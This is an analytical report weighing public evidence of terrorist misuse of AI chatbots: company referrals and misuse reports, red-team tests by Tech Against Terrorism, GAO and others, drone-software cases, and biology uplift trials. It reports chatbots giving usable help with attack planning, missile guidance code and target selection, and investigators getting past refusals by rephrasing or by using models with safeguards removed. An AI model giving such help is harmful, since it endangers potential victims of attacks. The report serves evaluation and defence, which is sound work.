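Islamic State supporters warn each other that AI companies may report them, and this concern has some basis. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI alerted police or other authorities to possible violence by ChatGPT users more than 200 times between July and September.

A company that runs a chatbot can see the user's questions and the chatbot's replies, whereas most of the known criminal cases include only the questions. The company's records could therefore show whether a terrorist who sought help got a usable answer. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published little that is relevant to terrorism.

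### What a company can see

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), when software flags a message, a trained reviewer reads it, the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier activity. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, have the account closed or send the case for a fuller investigation, which may lead to a police report. Users can appeal against a ban. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a similar process and adds that some leads come from intelligence partners and public sources.

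Reviewers normally see a conversation only after software has flagged it. If the software never flags an attacker's questions, the company may hold a full record of his plans without anyone there knowing.

Police can also request records themselves. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. Requests for other data rose from 224 to 620. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests from the earlier period. These figures cover all kinds of crime, so they do not show how many of the users were terrorism suspects. Some of the increase may be only because detectives have become used to making these requests.

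### What the misuse reports contain

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Most of the cases involve governments, hackers and fraudsters. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives authoritarian governments and scams as examples. In June 2025 OpenAI had described people who used its models to get IT jobs by deception. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarises a February 2026 report on romance scams, fake law firms and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covers two Chinese propaganda campaigns but no terrorist cases.

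Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It has sections on hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and rival companies' copying of Claude, but none on terrorism. However, two of its cases resemble what McCallum described.

In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, and when the test apparently failed, it went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic does not identify the group. The Houthis, an armed movement that the United States designated as a terrorist organisation in 2025, control most of northern Yemen, but that does not prove that the group belonged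 to them.

The Yemeni case shows that Claude gave a weapons programme usable answers. It is weaker evidence that Claude made the group more capable, because the group already had expertise and hardware, and Anthropic says it could see only part of the programme.

In the other case, a user linked to Iran had Claude gather public information on US warships and military personnel and recommend targets. Claude did much of this reconnaissance, which hardly appears in the public criminal cases. But the user seems to have been working for a state, and requests about warships are more conspicuous than requests about a railway station.

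Terrorism could be rare in these reports even if the companies come across it regularly. Fraud is a far more common crime than terrorism. A scam network or propaganda campaign may also use many accounts for months, which gives investigators a pattern to follow. Publishing the details helps other companies find the same people. Someone who asks about explosives one evening leaves no network to trace. If the company takes that person seriously, it will tell the police, who may not want it to publish anything before a trial. The person is therefore more likely to be among OpenAI's 200 referrals than in one of its misuse reports.

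The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they don't show how common any kind of misuse is. Exposing foreign propagandists also makes a company look better than admitting that its chatbot advised a bomber. One campaign in OpenAI's June 2026 report had links to accounts spreading false claims about OpenAI.

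The total number of bans is also little help in estimating how many terrorists use AI. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but people can lose an account for breaking any of its terms, including the rule against using Claude from countries it does not serve. One person or company can run thousands of accounts. A few would-be attackers among the banned users would barely change the total.

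A study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 is a better model. The researchers summarised the activity they had seen on each account. A similar study of people banned for planning violence could show how often they asked about weapons or targets, and how often Claude answered.

### When to tell the police

In 2025 OpenAI's reviewers could report a user to the police if they thought the user posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. A mass shooting in Canada the following year showed how important the requirement that a threat be imminent was.

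On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (paNOW, *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*, 2026). OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that software had flagged her account in June 2025. Staff reviewed it but did not tell the police because they did not see "credible and imminent planning".

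About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account, and the company's leaders overruled those who wanted to contact the Canadian police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the law firm Edelson that cites the Wall Street Journal. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) says that OpenAI approached the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting.

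There are no good grounds for counting the shooting as terrorism. Ground News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that the authorities still considered the motive unclear. O'Leary does not call it terrorism in her letter, and neither do the police in the statement quoted in the Vancouver Sun. O'Leary does not say what Van Rootselaar asked ChatGPT or how it replied, so the letter is not evidence that the chatbot helped Van Rootselaar. Families of victims have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was complicit, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). The lawsuits may eventually make the conversations public.

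In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, which is not imminent in any ordinary sense, and she may not have planned it yet. The case for calling the police is therefore clearer now than it was then. OpenAI applied its rule as written, which suggests that the rule was the problem. The ban achieved little because she also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

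O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising its criteria "several months ago", with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. Reviewers may now refer someone even if they have not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. She said OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI evidently did not apply them to accounts it had already banned.

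OpenAI published the revised rule in April 2026. It still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is close to the earlier wording that Edelson quotes. The main change is how much a user has to reveal before reviewers can decide the risk exists.

A looser rule will also produce more false alarms. Suppose software flags 10,000 people for violent messages, and ten of them will go on to attack someone. If reviewers picked out nine of those ten, and wrongly picked out only one in a hundred of the others, they would send the police the names of nine attackers and about 100 harmless people. Real reviewers are unlikely to be that accurate.

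Outsiders can't tell how accurate OpenAI's reviewers are. Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries received its 200 referrals, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Some of the people McCallum mentioned could have come to MI5's attention through these referrals, but nothing OpenAI has published shows this.

OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about cyberstalking in Florida. The other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Rijo says the man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so his detention must have begun in June, before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on. As Rijo describes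 them, neither case involved terrorism.

The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only his questions, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, investigators could see what he asked for but not whether ChatGPT provided it, although OpenAI could have known.

OpenAI announced further restrictions on 30 October. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and will be able to end a conversation if a user seems fixated on violence, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. OpenAI also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. These reports would be most useful if they gave the number of referrals that involved terrorism and the number that were mistaken.

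Anthropic has also referred cases to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two referrals within six weeks. One concerned a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa, who runs a consulting business, complains that Anthropic had published no threshold for either referral.

### What the companies miss

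Each company's records cover only its own service, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures would not include someone who asked Google's Gemini about an attack. No company's records would include someone who ran an open-weight model at home.

OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes find out about someone's use of private models, usually because the same person also used ChatGPT or Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned him. The Yemeni group had also built simulation software that did not need Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that misuse is rarely limited to one platform.

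This makes any trend in the companies' figures hard to interpret. If OpenAI made only 100 referrals next year, fewer people might be planning violence, or more of them might have moved to models that nobody monitors.

Harmful use is hard to spot when the questions look innocent, even on a hosted chatbot. Anthropic investigated a Russian user who was buying goods for military customers and found that his requests seemed "individually mundane". Reviewers can compare a question with others from the same account, but they usually don't have the information that MI5 or the police may have about the person asking.

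Companies also often have to guess a user's intent. In its discussion of biology, Anthropic says that people who openly state a malicious purpose are often not very sophisticated. The same is probably true of people who plan attacks, so the companies, like MI5, may mainly catch the careless ones. A company may never learn whether a user it banned was a terrorist or a novelist, and it counts the ban in its total either way.

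## Tests of whether chatbots help with attack planning

Researchers who pose as attackers put the same questions to many chatbots and read every reply, so they can find out how often AI gives a usable answer. That is mostly unclear from the criminal cases and extremists' own posts. Because the researchers write the questions themselves, they also don't have to guess what the user wanted, as a company reviewer reading a flagged conversation does.

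On 9 October 2026, four days before McCallum's speech, CBS News reported that three in five AI models had failed a test of their safeguards against terrorism, run by Tech Against Terrorism. On 18 November the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and other matters for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had each produced an attack plan that GAO's investigators judged viable.

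### Tech Against Terrorism's two tests

The October test followed a smaller pilot, which the organisation launched at the United Nations in July. In *Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's founder, Hadley (2026), says the researchers listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. Four of the models were available only through their developers, and the other 23 were open-weight.

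The researchers asked each question once, in writing, and graded the first reply. They did not argue with refusals or try to evade safeguards. The tests produced nearly 2,500 responses, about 90 for each model.

The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. About a third of the responses (32 percent, according to DW) gave help with a weapon or a mass-casualty attack beyond what an ordinary search would return. In 15 percent of responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. Hadley is right to count these as failures, since a warning won't stop someone who already means harm.

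Models refused around 80 percent of requests for information on explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or handing a series of planning tasks to AI. Hadley thinks this is because developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected. Another likely reason is that requests about detection and planning look more like ordinary ones.

The researchers also wrote each request in three versions, with the same technical content but a different reason for asking. Depending on the reason, models complied with 17 to 42 percent of requests. Many safeguards evidently depend on users being honest about their intentions, and terrorists have little reason to be honest.

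Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest in the pilot, and the Chinese company MiniMax's model was close behind. Open-weight models with their safeguards in place were therefore not always less safe than hosted ones. Two of the 27 models were copies whose safeguards other people had removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Without those two, the overall share of usable answers would fall from 32 percent to about 27 percent, assuming that every model received the same number of requests and that nearly all of the altered copies' answers were usable.

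The October test was much bigger. It rated more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that a terrorist plotting an attack might make, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). Some requests began, "I am a terrorist and I intend to cause mass harm." Real attackers would rarely be so candid, so these requests should have been easy for a model to refuse.

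Each model received a score out of 100. It failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. The second condition is strict. If 200 of the requests were about such subjects and a model had a 99 percent chance of refusing each one, independently of the others, it would have about a 13 percent chance of refusing all 200, so it would fail about 87 percent of the time. A model with a 99.9 percent chance of refusing each request would still fail about 18 percent of the time.

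A strict rule is defensible because one complete answer may be all an attacker needs. But the finding that three in five models failed doesn't measure how often models help, since a model would fail whether it answered one request in several hundred or all of them. The headline of Kitson (2026), *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, also somewhat overstates the actual figure of 60 percent.

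It is also unclear how many of the 130 models still had their safeguards. Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* says that the three in five failed after their safeguards had been removed, and that the original versions had refused such requests. But CBS News, which it cites, gives the same figure for AI models in general. One of Meta's small Llama models scored 97 in its original form and about 3 once altered.

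The number of altered copies affects how to interpret the headline figure that three-fifths of the 130 models, or 78, failed. If 60 were altered copies and all of them failed, only 18 of the other 70 did, or about a quarter, and the result would mostly point to a problem with open-weight models. If none were altered, 60 percent of ordinary models failed, which would point to a problem across the whole industry.

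Tech Against Terrorism has a stake in the subject, since Hadley argues that terrorism specialists should build tests like his and that developers should have to take terrorist misuse seriously as a separate category. But it also published the reassuring 2023 assessment, so it does not seem to raise the alarm regardless of what it finds.

### The Government Accountability Office's test

GAO tested fewer systems but pushed them much harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four most used AI platforms as of April 2026. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid. GAO ran the experiment once with each platform.

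GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four platforms at first refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators evaded these safeguards with common techniques. Each platform then produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The plans included targets, locations and methods, though the two for attacks on the electricity grid were vaguer about timing than the two for bombings.

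GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad (Siegel, 2026, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*). A bomb squad commander is much better placed to notice errors in information on explosives than the researchers in most safeguard tests. But none of these methods involves carrying out a plan, so "viable" means that informed people thought the plan could work.

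GAO's test is the best public evidence that chatbots can help with reconnaissance, which is half of McCallum's claim but hardly appears in the criminal cases. When the investigators asked for help with an attack, the platforms suggested places to attack, but GAO had to evade safeguards first. The suspects McCallum described may not have got that far, since he spoke only of people "seeking to exploit" AI.

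Nobody outside GAO and the companies can compare the four products, because GAO labelled them A to D at random and redacted information about the models as well as the details of the plans. Even if the products were named, one run of each is not enough to rank them. Four successes in four attempts do suggest that GAO was not just lucky, since that would happen one time in 16 if each attempt had an even chance of success. But the result does not show whether an attempt would succeed 60 percent of the time or nearly always.

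The four companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, told GAO that they test their systems continually, have several layers of protection and have strengthened their safeguards since the test. The safeguards may well be stronger, but GAO would have to repeat the test to find out how much difference the changes made.

*Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (Gettys, 2026) reports two more specific objections. The first, which is serious, was that GAO had no control group to show whether a search engine would have provided the same material. The second came from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok and pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, a type the company considers lower-risk and moderates under different rules. This defence is weaker because a terrorist can pay for a subscription too, although doing so leaves a payment record, which may be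 part of the company's reasoning.

One platform locked GAO's account, but only after giving it the information. Another erased part of a conversation about the grid after answering, possibly by mistake. A late lock could still help the police if someone at the company then reads the conversation and reports it.

Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked GAO for the test, said it was "a question of when, not if" someone would use AI to plan and carry out a major attack unless Congress acted. She wants a power to block models that lack adequate safeguards. GAO's findings support her concern about safeguards, but a test of four platforms cannot establish that her forecast is right.

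### Earlier tests

The best-known early study is *Generating Terror*, which Gabriel Weimann of the University of Haifa and colleagues published in CTC Sentinel in January 2024. They sent 2,250 prompts to five chatbot services. The prompts covered propaganda, recruitment and disinformation as well as attack planning, and some used techniques for evading safeguards. The chatbots produced the requested material about half the time.

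The difference between that half and the third in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot doesn't show that chatbots have become safer, though they may have. The two studies tested different products with different questions, and Weimann's team sometimes tried to evade safeguards, which Tech Against Terrorism never did. In 2024, Weimann's team also counted it as a success if a chatbot produced a hateful social media post, whereas the pilot's third covers only help with weapons and mass-casualty attacks that went beyond what an ordinary search would provide.

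Chatbots also make fewer mistakes than they did in 2024. If models now refuse more often but give much better answers when they reply, the danger could have grown while the success rate fell. The 2024 finding that safeguards are inconsistent still applies. Researchers could measure the trend by giving current models the 2024 prompts and having the same people grade both sets of answers.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN's investigations unit later tested ten chatbots that ordinary people use, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Between November and December 2025, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, a news report on the results, says the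 chatbots gave "actionable assistance" about 75 percent of the time and discouraged violence 12 percent of the time.

The chatbots differed greatly. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97 percent of them, while Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent. Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* takes its title from DeepSeek's sign-off to a user who had spoken of making a politician pay and then asked for information on firearms. Snapchat's My AI refused to discuss buying guns.

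"Actionable" is a broad category, though, and the 75 percent includes answers that would have saved an attacker a minute along with others that might have helped more. ChatGPT, for example, gave information about a campus to a user who had asked about school violence. A school may publish the same information for parents, but it was still wrong to give it to that user, and a human receptionist would probably have alerted someone.

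### From an answer to an advantage

All of these tests are mainly about whether a model answers. Measuring uplift takes a trial with a comparison group.

Researchers could recruit 200 people with no relevant training and divide them at random into two equal groups. Everyone would get the same task and time limit. One group would be allowed to use a chatbot and a search engine, and the other only a search engine. Specialists would then grade the plans.

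Suppose 40 of the 100 people with a chatbot produce a workable plan. If 35 of the people with only a search engine also succeed, the difference is five percentage points, which could easily be chance. If only five of them do, the chatbot has made a very large difference. A researcher who tested only the chatbot group could not distinguish these cases, but could truthfully report the alarming result that 40 percent of untrained people planned an attack with AI. The researchers should also record how long people take, since a chatbot might help them produce the same plan in an afternoon instead of a month.

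The specialists who grade the plans must not know which group wrote each one. Chatbots write fluently and confidently, and a specialist who knows that a plan came from one may give it a higher score because it reads well, or because he already believes that chatbots are dangerous. Removing the names isn't enough, because chatbots' style is easy to recognise. Someone would also need to put all the plans into the same plain format before they are graded.

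Researchers may not want to ask 200 volunteers to plan attacks, even as an exercise. They could instead set a harmless task that takes similar skills, such as organising a treasure hunt in a city the volunteers have never visited. This would show how useful AI is for research and planning, but chatbots would not refuse to help with a treasure hunt, so a separate test would have to measure how often they refuse when the purpose is violent. Researchers have already run trials with comparison groups on biological tasks, where the dangers are different.

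None of the attack-planning tests reported both a comparison group of people and judges who did not know the source of each answer.

| Test | Systems | Questions | Main result | Comparison with a search engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weimann and colleagues, published January 2024 | Five chatbot services | 2,250 prompts | About half succeeded | None reported |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, November to December 2025 | Ten popular chatbots | 18 scenarios | "Actionable assistance" about 75 percent of the time | None reported |
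| GAO, spring 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok | Two scenarios, one run per platform | Four plans judged viable | None, the companies objected |
| Tech Against Terrorism, pilot of July 2026 | 27 models | Nearly 2,500 graded responses | About a third gave usable help | Yes, with searches run by software |
| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | More than 130 models | Hundreds of requests | Three in five models failed | None reported |

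Tech Against Terrorism's pilot came closest to testing whether chatbots help with attack planning. For each prompt, an AI agent ran the equivalent web searches and collected what a competent person might have found in a similar time. The researchers then graded the difference between the search results and the model's answer. They found that 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine gave accurate information that someone could have acted on.

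This comparison is much better than assuming that every answer gives an attacker an advantage, and it shows that "everything is on the internet anyway" is too simple a reply. But it compares only texts, and people differ in how well they can use them. A novice may not understand a correct answer, or may make a mistake that no written answer warned him about. The "at least one" standard is also easy to meet, since each model gave about 90 responses. Hadley does not say whether the graders knew which texts came from a model.

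GAO instead compared how long planning takes with and without AI. It said that the information was not new, but that the platforms had combined it into plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". If that is right, the platforms provided uplift by saving time, even though every fact was public. A plotter who would have lost interest in the second month might finish in a day. But GAO measured only the hours. No one carried out the same task without AI, so the weeks and months are an estimate. The evidence that AI gives plotters an advantage depends on that estimate, because the test itself showed only that the platforms would answer.

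### Why the tests may overstate the danger

GAO's investigators were professionals who knew how to evade safeguards and could recognise a good answer. An angry 17-year-old may give up at the first refusal or believe a wrong answer. GAO says the time needed could vary with the user's experience. But the investigators used common techniques, so inexperience is less of an obstacle than it would be if they had invented new ones.

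The choice of scenarios matters more. GAO's scenarios were large bombs and attacks on the electricity grid, which take planning and technical knowledge, so there is a lot a chatbot could help with. Chatbots would probably help much less in a test on the simple attacks that make up much of MI5's work.

An attacker also needs more than a plan. The 14-year-old in Singapore had no money for a bomb, and a better plan would not have changed that. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin (2026) argue in CTC Sentinel that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they do. Hadley cites their article and agrees with most of it. Broekaert and Clarke point out that people who study terrorism have often assumed that a new technology must bring mass violence because it makes new tactics possible, and have often been wrong.

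The tests also assess only the chatbot's replies, so they leave out what the company might do afterwards. An attacker who spent 12 hours evading ChatGPT's safeguards would have his plan, but he would also have left OpenAI a long record of his intentions, which its staff might pass to the police.

### Why they may understate it

Hadley calls the figures from Tech Against Terrorism's pilot a lower bound because the researchers asked no follow-up questions. Chatbot users often rephrase a request when they don't get what they want. The pilot also left out images, other media and AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks on their own. GAO allowed hours for each platform, and all four eventually gave it what it asked for. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but persistence clearly makes some difference.

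Short tests also miss encouragement. Hadley argues that a model that refuses to give technical instructions may still ease people's doubts or make them feel that somebody takes their plans seriously, and that small amounts of encouragement add up over a long conversation. The mixed effect of Jaswant Singh Chail's chatbot partly supports this argument, and a test that grades one reply at a time would have missed that effect.

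GAO tested only hosted chatbots, so its results don't cover open-weight models, which a cautious terrorist has more reason to choose. Tech Against Terrorism did test open-weight models, and the two altered copies it tested refused almost nothing. In April 2026, US officials demonstrated models with and without safeguards to members of Congress. Gabe Evans, a congressman from Colorado, said afterwards that the models without safeguards "gave answers to all of those things", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. People watching a demonstration can see that a model answers, but they can less easily judge whether its answers are right.

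That difference matters especially for altered models. Hadley notes that removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. He worries that somebody will remove them from one of the largest open-weight models and offer the altered model as an online service to anyone with an account. Users would then have a strong model that never refuses, without needing the expensive hardware to run it. None of these tests compared what an untrained person could do with such a model to what they could do with a search engine.

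## Drones and biological weapons

McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance and attack methods. He claimed less about two other dangers, saying that AI-enabled drones were "adding a new twist" and that AI's potential to "change the stakes" on biological weapons was "not yet realised".

The public evidence on drones is limited, and the best of it concerns people nobody has called terrorists. Researchers have studied the biological risk more closely and have run trials with a comparison group of people, which the tests of attack planning lacked.

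### Three meanings of a drone threat

Someone who warns about terrorists, AI and drones may mean any of these:

- a terrorist flies an ordinary drone;
- a terrorist asks AI for help with building or using a drone;
- software on the drone steers it or picks its target.

Terrorists have used ordinary drones. Islamic State dropped small bombs from commercial models during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, years before ChatGPT. The Coventry man whom McCallum mentioned in 2024 designed an armed drone for Islamic State. CNN reports that in the October speech McCallum also accused a state, Russia, of trying to destroy a cargo plane in Germany with a drone full of explosives. A person can fly a drone into a target using a camera feed and a controller, so a drone attack isn't in itself evidence that AI was used.

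There is much less evidence that terrorists have asked AI for help with drones. Broekaert and Clarke found only talk of using AI to write code for a drone, and none of the ten criminal cases described earlier involved one.

The most detailed public case comes from Anthropic, which banned a small group in Russia that had used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The group designed the swarm to choose targets, including people, and strike them without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not describe an attack. It thinks they were freelancers with ties to a university, not part of the Russian state. They set up their demonstration around front-line areas of Ukraine, so they seem to have been building a weapon for the war.

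This case is relevant to terrorism because the group was small and did not belong to an army. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, which would have made it harder to notice. But Anthropic says the people in its weapons-development cases already had expertise and access to hardware. Claude may have saved these programmers a lot of work without being able to give a teenager planning an attack the same skills.

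That could change as models improve. Anthropic has begun testing its models on simulated weapons tasks, such as engineering a drone to strike a moving target, and reports that they are consistently improving. But the tests do not measure how much the models would add to what an attacker could do without them.

McCallum did not describe a terrorist attack or plot using a drone that found its own target, and none appears in the court cases, extremist publications and company records discussed earlier. MI5 may know of one, and the technology exists, but terrorists have less reason to want it than armies do. Self-steering drones are most valuable on a battlefield, where the enemy is trying to stop both the drone and its pilot, and civilians rarely have that kind of protection.

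Good software of this kind may also still be hard to get. Anthropic describes hackers who stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Their methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage. They might not have bothered if they could easily have made something as good. But they may have wanted to learn how to defeat the system, in which case the theft is weak evidence of how hard it is to build.

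The phrase "AI-enabled" is also ambiguous. Many drones sold to hobbyists can hold their position in a wind and fly home by themselves, and some can follow a moving person. If McCallum was counting features like these, a terrorist could have an AI-enabled drone without knowing it. If he meant a drone that selects victims, he was describing a far more serious threat. He could have said which he meant without helping anyone build either kind of drone.

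### Trials of AI in biology

"Not yet realised" is also ambiguous. AI may not yet be good enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, or it may be good enough but nobody has used it successfully. Trials with volunteers can help assess whether AI is good enough, but they don't show whether anyone has tried to use it this way.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic published trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together resemble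 the process of building a virus. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Two other studies tested written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) gave novices biological problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked non-experts to write instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses and published the result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as AISI's first public overview of two years of testing.

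| Study | What people had to do | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Hands-on laboratory work | Internet without AI | 4 of 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, against 5 of 76 without it |
| Zhang | Solve problems on a computer | Internet without AI | People with AI were about four times as accurate |
| AISI | Write laboratory instructions | Internet without AI | People with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions |

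AISI's figure is a ratio of odds, and reading it as a ratio of probabilities would exaggerate the effect. If 20 percent of the internet group had written workable instructions, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54 percent of the AI group had, which is less than three times the percentage. This is still a large effect, and AISI's range of uncertainty, from 2.8 to 7.9, makes chance an unlikely explanation.

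AI therefore helped people a great deal with written tasks but much less with laboratory work. In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because videos can show the hand movements involved. The chatbots often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and their users found them less useful in the last week than in the second.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as without AI, the difference could have been due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and at almost every intermediate step. After pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

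The volunteers had some advantages over a terrorist and some disadvantages. They had a fully equipped laboratory, which a plotter would have to find or build, and they used models with some safety filters switched off. But they worked without a colleague to consult, in four-hour sessions for only eight weeks, while a determined group could take years.

AISI is more confident that AI helps with hands-on work. It reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But the heaviest users may have done better because they were the most diligent. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between AI use and success in the task that most people completed.

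A bigger problem with all this evidence is its age. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025. Models are much stronger now. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, and contrasts them with its current models, which need stricter safeguards. Zhang also found that the models often did better alone than novices using them, which suggests that people could get more out of the same models by learning to use them better. The small effect in the laboratory trial is best treated as specific to the summer of 2025.

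### Who has tried to misuse AI for biology

Anthropic has published five cases of possible biological misuse of Claude and banned the users involved. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that they got around controls that block access from certain regions and disguised the purpose of their work. Some of that work may have been gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new abilities. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes the users as researchers doing advanced work that could have peaceful or military uses.

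These people already had training and may have had laboratories, unlike the "comparatively low sophistication actors" McCallum was worried about. The cases fit better with Filippa Lentzos's view that states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate danger. They also don't contradict "not yet realised", since research that could contribute to a weapon is still far from producing one, and some of it may have been legitimate science by people who wanted to use a product unavailable in their country.

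AI companies guard biology more carefully than most subjects. AISI measured how long its experts needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed ten minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. But its experts have defeated the safeguards of every system they have tested, and they found open-weight models particularly hard to protect. The better safeguards will therefore mostly stop people who lack skill and who also don't know of another model or can't afford one.

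### The argument from severity

McCallum said he gave "the greatest weight" to biological misuse, although he also said it had not happened. The press reports don't quote a full explanation from him, but the usual argument is that a biological attack, though very unlikely in any given year, could kill so many people that it deserves more attention than attacks that happen often.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each year there is a 90 percent chance of a knife attack that kills three people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a biological attack that kills 100,000. Over many years, knife attacks would kill an average of 2.7 people a year and biological attacks would kill an average of 100, even though most people would live their whole lives without seeing a biological attack.

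On these numbers, if AI made the biological attack just 10 percent more likely, the average would rise by ten deaths a year, more than all the knife attacks cause. A trial of 153 people is too small to detect a 10 percent effect. McCallum could therefore accept everything in Hong and colleagues' paper and still rank biological weapons first.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows how to estimate the one-in-1,000 chance. If the true figure were one in 100,000, the biological attack would average only one death a year and the knife attacks would come first. Experts could easily disagree by that much. Anyone free to choose the probability can put almost any catastrophe at the top of the list, and a year without an attack would be little evidence against their estimate, because it predicts no attack in most years.

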